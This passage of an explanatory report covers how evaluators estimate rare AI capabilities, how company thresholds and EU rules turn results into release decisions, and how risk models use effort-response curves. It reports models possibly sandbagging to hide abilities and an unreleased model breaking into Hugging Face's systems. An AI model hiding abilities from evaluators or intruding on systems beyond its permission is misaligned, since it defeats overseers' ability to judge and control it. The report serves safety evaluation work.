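Højmark and colleagues found a basic flaw in this formula. If every action the model proposes would work, the probability for that step should be close to 1, but the formula never gives more than 1/2, so ten trivial steps would reduce the estimate to 0.1% or less. In their tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed a simple number-doubling task 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%. Across the ten tasks, the estimates were always too low and had little relation to the true rates. No conversion formula can fix this, because adding enough trivial steps to an easy task gives it the same score as a hard one.

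On the one rarely solved task, the method's estimate of 0.8% was closer to the true rate than the milestone estimate, probably by luck. The method is more useful for showing that the model can produce the right action at every step than for estimating how often it would do so unaided.

Importance sampling uses a similar idea with correct weights. The evaluator alters the model so that the rare output becomes common, then corrects for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular output, each occurrence counts as 1/100. Angell and colleagues used this to estimate how often five small models would give harmful answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling, and a set of about 500 samples was enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. They tested only single answers, not agents.

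Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physics, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since adapted it to language models. The software generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy some of the partial responses that look likely to lead to the rare output and drop some of the others. Each response has a weight, which its copies share, so five copies of a response with weight 1/100 get 1/500 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the rare output. On average it equals the true rate, even if the software is bad at spotting promising responses, though bad choices make it less precise. Unlike the milestone method, this one doesn't assume a fixed route. Applying it to a network intrusion would mean copying the state of the whole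 network along with the agent's record.

### Forecasting from a small test

Companies face a similar problem when they test a few thousand requests and then release a model to millions of people. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to appear once a model is in wide use. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict such behaviour in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

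Their method starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests is likely to contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

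ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. They then assume that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a straight line, aψ + b. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts this for many kinds of data, namely those whose extremes follow a Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests, they find the score that a share of 1/n should exceed.

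In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 10^−6 probability of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−3. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will halve with each further tenfold increase, giving 10^−1.5 (about 3%) for 10,000 requests and 10^−0.75 (about 18%) for 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have shown no harmful answers.

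In the main experiments, the researchers generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the researchers' method.

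To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a keyword in it, which is only a proxy for useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers to 10,000 requests and checked them for a relevant keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

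The forecasts also assume that later requests will resemble the tested ones. An attacker who changes approach after each refusal violates that assumption. The method needs at least ten requests with measurable probabilities, so it can't produce a forecast from results that are all zero. Jones and colleagues studied unwanted answers, and it is unclear whether the same straight line would describe an agent's success at long tasks.

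### Zeros that end suddenly

Sometimes every model in a series scores close to zero until one does well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and said that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. If that is right, a score near zero may mean that the model really lacks the ability, and it doesn't help predict whether the next model will have it.

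Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their account, a model's chance of getting each part of an answer right may improve smoothly while its score stays near zero. Suppose all ten tokens of an answer must be right. If the chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 60%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The model would most likely score zero on a 100-question test both times, although its success rate has increased sixfold. Further gains per token would then produce a sudden jump in the score, as they did with the 32-step intrusion.

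Evaluators can look for such hidden progress by counting completed steps or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer. The success rate is at least that high, because other answers may also be correct. This probability is much less useful for agents, because they can usually succeed in a huge number of ways.

Finer measures don't remove every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at different stages of training. Both the number of correct answers and the probability of the correct answer began to improve only after the models' error in predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey with later updates, describes an experiment in which models learned facts from invented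 biographies mixed with web pages. As the models got larger or the share of biographies rose, learning began abruptly, even by a continuous measure of prediction error. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had themselves acknowledged that some jumps might be genuine.

A score of zero therefore has at least two possible explanations, and a finer measure, such as the number of steps completed, can help tell them apart. If agents complete more steps with each new model but never finish, the success rate is probably small and rising. If they make no more progress than before, the current model is more likely to lack the ability, but the lack of progress is weak evidence about its successor. The model that Sun and colleagues trained on programming puzzles made almost no progress for a long time before its success rate rose sharply.

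## How do developers and regulators turn success rates into a yes-or-no decision?

If a model fails 300 independent attempts at an intrusion, an evaluator can put an upper limit of about 1% on its success rate under those conditions. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model and how closely to guard it. Companies set capability thresholds partly to settle these decisions in advance. But Anthropic and OpenAI describe most of their thresholds in words rather than as success rates, so somebody has to judge whether test results match the description.

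### What the thresholds specify

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold, called "High", for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats.

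Both definitions are about uplift, but neither sets a minimum. A model that raised novices' success rate from 1% to 3% could be judged to meet them or not. OpenAI does specify a baseline, the tools available in 2021, so a new model can count as helpful even if its competitors already offer the same help.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more specific about the attackers' resources. It assumes a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold does not specify how many attempts the team makes or how often it must succeed.

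The thresholds for automated AI research contain numbers, but these describe effects on the world, so no test can measure them directly. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. OpenAI's highest level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

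| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate or number of attempts | Not in the thresholds | Not in the thresholds |
| Actors in the weapons thresholds | People with basic technical training; for novel weapons, a well-funded team | Novices with basic relevant training; at the higher level, experts or the model by itself |
| Elicitation | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Enough to detect the threshold abilities, with an allowance for sandbagging |
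| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A committee of the board |

OpenAI's allowance for sandbagging is a safety margin for abilities that tests miss. Evaluators must either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. The second option is hard to apply, because evaluators have little to base the bound on when a model is hiding an ability.

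Crossing a threshold also has different consequences in the two policies. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, which must halt until the company has specified adequate ones. Anthropic similarly promised in its first policy, from 2023, to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

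Anthropic dropped that general promise in February 2026. Its policy now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. It still promises to delay its work in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

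### From pass marks to arguments

A policy could avoid much of this vagueness by setting a pass mark. Suppose a task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and the model crosses the threshold if it solves at least three of five tasks. The rule is easy to apply, but the result depends partly on luck. A model with a 10% success rate on every task would cross the threshold in 77% of tests, and a model with a 5% rate would cross it in 32%.

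Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance, with two numerical allowances for abilities the tests might miss. Evaluators were to use computation equal to 1% of a reference amount to elicit the model's abilities, and the tests were to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between the current model and one that would reach the threshold.

A buffer like this can disappear without a new training run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that some improvements in prompts, tools and the like raised performance by more than a twentyfold increase in training computation would. An improvement of that size, discovered after the tests, could use up a sixfold buffer.

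Anthropic had trouble meeting its own numerical standards in the policy's first year. In a review of that year, published in its update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting for step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several outputs. It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because available methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that the risk from these lapses was low.

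In October 2024 it replaced the preset tests with a requirement for an affirmative case, an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold. It reasoned that preset tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Elicitation no longer had a fixed budget and instead had to match the effort the company expected from potential adversaries. The company also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much the results would improve with further research.

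This change also reversed the burden of proof. Under a pass mark, a developer can carry on as before until a model passes. When the developer must show that a model is far from the threshold, a weak test doesn't help, because the model could have failed because of flaws in the test.

When a decision rests on an argument, someone has to judge that argument, and this gets harder as models approach the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to analyse the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so less depended on whether its judgement about the threshold was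 right.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes among its main claims that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly with scale.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic used the affirmative-case rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The model's results no longer supported a confident claim that it was well short of the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it judged that it could not rule this out, which was enough reason under its policy to apply the stricter safeguards.

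The safeguards also depended on a judgement about who the attackers would be. Anthropic had two standards at ASL-3, one for protecting the model's weights from theft and one for preventing misuse by users. That same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for states from the attackers that the theft standard had to protect against. It reasoned that the main danger in its weapons scenario was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, than through theft.

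The protections against misuse include classifiers, programs that screen for harmful requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. If Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, these measures needlessly burdened the company and the users whose legitimate questions the classifiers blocked. The company can keep such measures while it continues testing, or relax them later, but it couldn't have undone a successful attack.

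### Astra

OpenAI acted on unconfirmed risks for some time before it rated a model Critical. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. At that rate of progress, a developer that waited for confirmation might have only weeks to build safeguards.

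A model with tools reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It then moved tests into isolated environments, added encryption to protect the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also told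 the US government it would delay the release.

By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it worked out how to take control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and how an ordinary user of a well-protected operating system could gain full control.

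OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts behind the experts' findings. The omission matters less for this kind of threat than for many others, because an attacker can search for flaws on a private copy of the software and ignore the failures. One working exploit shows that the model can produce one, but readers would need the number of attempts to judge how much effort it takes.

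The larger gap is in the number of systems. The threshold requires exploits of all severity levels in many critical systems, but the announcement describes successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. These are among the hardest targets in ordinary use, so it is reasonable to infer that Astra could also exploit many easier ones, though another company could have called for more tests after seeing the same results. The UK institute's later results on the Zero Energy range support OpenAI's conclusion.

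OpenAI also acted less abruptly than its framework's wording suggests. Under the framework, the company is supposed to halt development after a Critical rating until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on August 28. Four days later, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on September 3, with more limited access to its advanced hacking abilities.

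Deciding that the safeguards were adequate raised the same problem as deciding that the model was dangerous. On a set of deliberately difficult jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts with the same odds would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, so this isn't an estimate of the actual risk, but it shows why a refusal rate should be reported with a number of attempts. In another test, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI counted the defence as successful only if it held in all of a given number of attacks.

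OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which again leaves the cutoff to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the level of assurance required is very unclear. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework.

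### The European rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about effort than either company. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, commits signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to guard against sandbagging. They must match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and give the model tools and scaffolds similar to those it is expected to have in use. A test with a small token budget and no tools would therefore be inadequate if realistic misusers could give the model more tokens and some tools.

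The requirement still lets the developer decide who the realistic attackers are. A lone novice and a criminal group with $1 million would justify very different tests of the same model. The Code also lets developers define their own levels of acceptable risk, so it doesn't set a success rate at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, so a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in another way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the Code and is also the safety framework that a California law requires.

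### Arguments for yes-or-no triggers

With a yes-or-no trigger, people know what they have to do. Engineers who know that a certain ability will require stronger security can start building that security before a model has the ability. Anthropic considers this pressure to prepare one of its policy's past successes, and now publishes safety goals partly to maintain that pressure.

Triggers also let a company commit itself before it knows what it will have to give up to keep the commitment. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023, when its models were far below the Critical level. In August 2026 it had a valuable model almost ready and competitors close behind. If it had waited until then to decide how much risk was acceptable, it would have had a strong incentive to choose a level that Astra met.

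A regulator can also enforce a trigger more easily than a general duty to keep risk low, because it can check whether a company ran its tests, reached a conclusion and added the safeguards it had promised. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Outside checks work best on procedure, though. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, but the reviewers don't focus on whether its conclusions were right.

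These advantages depend on the commitment lasting. A company can rewrite its policy to remove a trigger that has become burdensome, and critics could say Anthropic did this when it dropped its promise to pause. A law is harder to rewrite, which also makes a misplaced threshold slower to correct.

### Arguments against them

Thresholds chosen in advance can be badly wrong. Under Anthropic's first policy, an early level of ability to survive and spread without human help would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this level of ability didn't justify them, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. A list of thresholds could also miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to include.

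A threshold can also leave out dangerous ways of using a model. To reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, a model must automate attacks, automate finding and exploiting flaws, or remove some other bottleneck to large-scale attacks. According to the critique of the 2025 framework, models might greatly strengthen human hackers before they automate the work. An evaluator who concentrated on automation could miss that uplift.

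Thresholds give developers a reason to test weakly. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it solves three of five tasks at least once, and it succeeds on 5% of its attempts. With ten attempts per task, it crosses the threshold in 32% of tests, but with 30 attempts it does so in 93%. A developer who wanted to avoid new duties could simply make fewer attempts. Developers may also test weakly without meaning to, because people who are satisfied with a result have little reason to keep looking for a better scaffold.

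Requiring an affirmative case reduces this incentive, but the people who judge the argument still work for the company. Anthropic must commission an outside review of a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. For other reports, outside review is a goal under the company's policy.

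Two models with nearly the same success rate can fall on opposite sides of a threshold, leaving their developers with very different obligations. A company therefore has the most to gain from a generous judgement when its model is just over the threshold. Intermediate levels would make the jump in obligations smaller. Anthropic suggests that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI instead went from four levels in its first framework to two in its second. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the two lower levels were still useful for describing how dangerous a model was, even though they hardly restricted anything.

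### Comparing the costs of mistakes

A company can make a yes-or-no decision without being sure of the facts, just as someone can decide to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. The company needs a probability and an idea of how bad each mistake would be.

Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Let C be the cost of those safeguards, and H the expected harm they would prevent if the model is that dangerous. The company pays C whether or not the safeguards turn out to be necessary, and they prevent harm worth qH on average. They are worth adding if

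q > C / H

A false alarm wastes C, the price of the safeguards. The net loss from a miss is H − C, because the harm H happens but the company doesn't pay for the safeguards. The larger this loss is compared with C, the lower the probability at which it makes sense to act.

Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If running a model would otherwise cost $1 billion a year, similar monitoring would cost $200 million. If that monitoring would prevent $10 billion in expected harm from a dangerous model, it is worth adding once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. If halting development would cost $3 billion and prevent the same harm, a halt is worthwhile once that probability exceeds 30%.

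The same estimate can therefore justify one action and not another. At a probability of 10%, the company should add the monitoring but not halt development. This could explain why OpenAI tightened security and paused some work in August before deciding whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

The cutoff also helps to explain why a failed test may not be enough to avoid stronger safeguards. Suppose the company starts with a 10% probability that the model is dangerous, and that its test would detect a dangerous model 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

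(10% × 20%) / (10% × 20% + 90%) ≈ 2.2%

That is still above the 2% cutoff, so the company should add the monitoring. If better elicitation had raised the detection rate to 95%, the same negative result would have lowered the probability to about 0.6%, and the monitoring would not have been worth its cost. A developer can therefore save money by testing more thoroughly if its policy takes the quality of the test into account. Under a simple pass mark, both tests would have led to the same decision.

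The cutoff rises if the company counts only its own losses. If it would bear a tenth of the harm, H falls to $1 billion and the cutoff rises to 20%. The company would then skip the monitoring at a probability of 10%, even though society would be better off with it. This is a strong reason for someone outside the company to set the cutoff, or at least check it.

Estimating H is the hardest part. It depends on how many people would misuse the model, how much they would spend and how often they would succeed, with and without the safeguards. Two models on the same side of a capability threshold can differ greatly in all of these.

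## How can a risk model represent capability as a curve of success against effort?

A risk model is a calculation of how much harm to expect and how likely it is. An analyst can include an AI system's ability in a risk model as an effort-response curve, S(e), which gives the chance that an actor who spends effort e succeeds at a dangerous task. Each curve applies to one task, one AI model, one date and one level of defence. The date matters because a better scaffold published later could raise the curve even if the AI model's weights stay the same.

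S(e) describes a whole campaign, which may include repeated attempts, longer runs, a better scaffold and further training. If the actor only repeats identical, independent attempts, S(e) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, where k is the available effort divided by the effort per attempt. An actor doesn't have to use all the available effort, so S(e) shouldn't fall as e rises.

Researchers have begun to measure success against effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) criticises success rates that ignore the effort an attack takes, and instead estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of strategies and conversation turns. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots the success of security agents against the money and tokens they use. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, success rose with the budget, though unevenly.

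### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers describe a machine by the chance that it will run for a given time without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, looked for a similar measure of security. They replaced time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Effort includes money, elapsed time, experience and ability. It also covers attacks that take almost no time, such as offering a bribe, where the chance of success depends on the size of the bribe.

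Let E be the effort that the next breach will take. Nobody knows E in advance, so it is a random quantity. The chance that the system withstands an effort e is R(e) = P(E > e), and the attacker's chance of success is

S(e) = 1 − R(e) = P(E ≤ e)

The simplest curve assumes that each extra dollar has the same chance λ of producing a breach, however much the attacker has already spent. Then S(e) = 1 − exp(−λe), the formula for independent attempts when each attempt is very small. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks are so simple. An attacker who tries the most promising ideas first will get less from each dollar as those ideas fail, while one who learns from failure will get more. These effects might roughly cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues thought only experiments could settle the question.

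They also doubted that unlimited effort makes a breach certain. If there is a 40% chance that the target has no usable weakness, S(e) levels off at 60%.

Littlewood and colleagues treated the curve separately from how much effort attackers spend over time. This is useful because different evidence bears on each. A better scaffold changes S(e), while the arrival of a well-funded criminal group changes the number of actors and their budgets. Littlewood and colleagues also argued that a system has no single level of security apart from its environment. An AI model's curve likewise depends on who is using it, since an expert will usually get more out of $10,000 than a novice. A risk model can account for this with a separate curve for each type of actor.

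### Borrowing from earthquake engineering

In *Probabilistic Seismic Safety Study of an Existing Nuclear Power Plant*, Kennedy, Cornell and colleagues (1980) estimated how likely an earthquake was to cause a core melt at the Oyster Creek plant. They combined estimates of how often ground motion of each strength would occur with estimates of how likely each structure or piece of equipment was to fail at that strength. A curve of the chance of failure against the strength of ground motion is called a fragility curve.

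In their model, the ground motion that a structure can withstand is

A = (median estimate) × R × U

R stands for randomness. Two earthquakes with the same peak strength can shake a building differently, and more data won't change that. U stands for uncertainty, which comes from imperfect knowledge of the materials and from approximations in the calculations. Both have a median of 1 and are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves, with spreads β_R and β_U. Kennedy and colleagues preferred this approach to a single probability of failure that mixes randomness with uncertainty and doesn't show how large its error might be.

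The same form can describe an attack, with effort in place of ground motion and a successful attack in place of a structural failure. If the effort needed has a lognormal distribution, the curve is

S(e) = Φ(ln(e/m) / β)

where m is the effort that gives a 50% chance of success, β is the spread, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. When β is ln 10, or about 2.3, each tenfold increase in effort moves the actor one standard deviation along the bell curve. The chance of success is then 2.3% with a hundredth of m, 15.9% with a tenth, 50% with m itself, 84.1% with ten times m and 97.7% with a hundred times m.

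A smaller β makes the curve steeper, and as β approaches zero, the curve becomes a step at m. The yes-or-no view of capability is therefore a special case of the curve, provided it comes with a stated budget.

The lognormal form is an assumption, and it won't suit every attack. The curve approaches 100% as effort grows, so an analyst who thinks the target may have no weakness should multiply it by a ceiling such as 60%. With m at $10,000 and β at ln 10, the chance of success per extra dollar falls steadily once the actor has spent about $50. That fits an attacker who tries the best ideas first, but not one who learns a great deal from early failures.

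### Three budgets

Suppose that 90% of the people who would attempt an attack have $100 to spend, 9% have $10,000 and 1% have $1 million. If f(e) is the share of actors with budget e, the average chance of success is

P = Σ f(e) S(e)

Salmon and Whittaker (2015), in *Including Correlated Failure Modes in Seismic Fragilty Analysis*, give the earthquake version of this sum, which weights the chance of failure at each strength of shaking by how often such shaking occurs. The table applies the sum to the three budgets with β = ln 10 and three values of m:

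| Budget | Share of actors | m = $100,000 | m = $10,000 | m = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| $10,000 | 9% | 15.9% | 50% | 84.1% |
| $1 million | 1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Average over all actors | | 2.4% | 7.5% | 22.8% |

When m is $10,000, 1,000 actors would succeed about 75 times, and 45 of those successes would come from the 90 people with $10,000. If m falls to $1,000, the total rises to almost 230, and about 143 of the successes come from people with $100. The best-funded actors add little to the increase because they would nearly always have succeeded when m was $10,000. An evaluator who tested only what a million-dollar team could do would see almost no difference between the two cases.

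The table can also describe uplift. Suppose that m is $100,000 without an AI model and $10,000 with it. The AI model makes success about 17 times as likely for someone with $100, about three times as likely for someone with $10,000, and only 1.2 times as likely for someone with $1 million. The same tenfold cut in the effort needed produces all three ratios. Safeguards increase the effort needed. If monitoring raised m from $1,000 to $10,000, the average chance of success would fall from 22.8% to 7.5%.

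An analyst with only a yes-or-no input has to replace the curve with something cruder. If "yes" means that everybody succeeds and "no" means that nobody does, the average success rate is either 100% or 0%. A more careful analyst might assume that anyone who can spend at least m succeeds. This gives 10% when m is $10,000, which happens to be close to the curve's 7.5%. When m is $1,000, the curve's average triples, but this method still gives 10% because nobody's budget lies between the two values.

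Even a good estimate of m may not be enough. With m at $10,000, halving β lowers the average success rate to 5.5%, and doubling β raises it to 19.6%. An evaluator who ran every test with a $10,000 budget would measure a 50% success rate at all three values of β. The averages differ mainly because β changes how often actors with $100 succeed, and they make up 90% of all actors.

The curve also has to include every route to success. Salmon and Whittaker point out that earthquake analysts often judge a structure's chance of failure by its weakest part alone, even though the structure could fail in several ways. In their simulations, the weakest part accounted for 76% of the total chance of failure when another part was nearly as weak and only loosely correlated with it. An intruder may likewise have two routes into a network, and a curve for only the easier one would understate the chance of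 getting in.

### Capability in an existing risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate risk from the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. To connect these factors to capability, they pick a task from a standard test and ask experts to imagine an AI model that solves it more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate each factor for attackers who have that model.

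The result is a probability, but the input describing the AI model is close to yes-or-no. Suppose one AI model solves the next hardest task 40% of the time and another never solves it. Both fit the description, so both get the same estimates. But in five independent attempts, the first model would have a 92% chance of solving that task at least once. Experts might allow for this when they estimate the number of attempts, though the description includes no instruction to do so.

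In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and no single factor was the main cause of the increase overall. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also criticise policies that rely on capability thresholds alone, because a developer that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

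In practice, the factors affect one another. More people may attempt an attack if it becomes cheaper. The SaferAI methodology acknowledges that it omits this link between the chance of success and the number of actors. In the example with three budgets, cutting m from $10,000 to $1,000 triples the number of successes if 1,000 people try in both cases. If the lower cost also attracts another 1,000 people with the same mix of budgets, successes increase sixfold, from 75 to about 457.

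### The same average, with different uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model succeeds in 1% of attempts on average. The evaluator may have run the test many thousands of times and know that the rate is 1%. Or the evaluator may think there is a 10% probability that the model succeeds in 10% of attempts and a 90% probability that it can't do the task at all, which also averages 1%.

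If the rate is known to be 1%, an actor who makes 50 independent attempts has a 39.5% chance of at least one success. In the uncertain case, the chance is

10% × (1 − 0.9^50) ≈ 9.9%

Now suppose 20 such actors make 50 attempts each. With a known rate of 1%, at least one of them almost certainly succeeds. In the uncertain case, the chance is still only about 10%, because every actor uses the same AI model. If it can't do the task, all 20 fail, however many times they try.

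The expected number of successful attempts is ten in both cases. If the rate is known, the actual number would usually be between about 4 and 16, so ten is a good forecast. If the rate is uncertain, there is a 90% chance of no successes and a 10% chance of around 100, so exactly ten would almost never occur. The difference matters to a government that can cope with ten attacks but not with 100.

### Draw the curve once

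Analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation for such problems, which means having a computer draw random values many times and counting the outcomes. They have to decide how often to draw each uncertain quantity. In the uncertain case above, the choice has a large effect:

| When the simulation draws the success rate | One actor succeeds within 50 attempts | At least one of 20 actors succeeds |
|---|---|---|
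| Once per simulated world | 9.9% | 10% |
| Again for each actor | 9.9% | 88% |
| Again for each attempt | 39.5% | almost 100% |

Only the top row is right. A simulation that redraws the rate for each attempt treats the AI model as if it could gain or lose the ability between attempts. Every attempt then has an independent 1% chance of success, and the results no longer reflect the evaluator's uncertainty. Redrawing the rate for each actor gives the right answer for one actor but not for the group, because it assumes that the AI model might be able to do the task for one actor but not for another with the same skills and budget.

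The error comes from redrawing the success probability S for each actor. If n actors share one unknown S, the chance that all of them fail is the average of (1 − S)^n over the possible values of S. A simulation that redraws S for each actor calculates (1 − average S)^n instead, which is lower whenever S is uncertain and n is more than 1. The simulation therefore overstates the chance of at least one success and understates the chance of many successes.

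For an attack that needs several steps to work, multiplying the average success rates instead underestimates the chance of success if the same unknown ability affects every step. The same was true of the milestone estimates.

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the same issue. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in 2009 that it arises when analysts use the same uncertain parameter for two or more events, such as the failures of two similar pumps. If the failure rate is higher than they think, it is higher for both pumps. In later guidance, the NRC warns that ignoring this correlation leads analysts to underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty about it. A plant with a backup pump is in danger only if both pumps fail, so ignoring the correlation makes the danger look smaller than it is, as it does for an attack with several steps.

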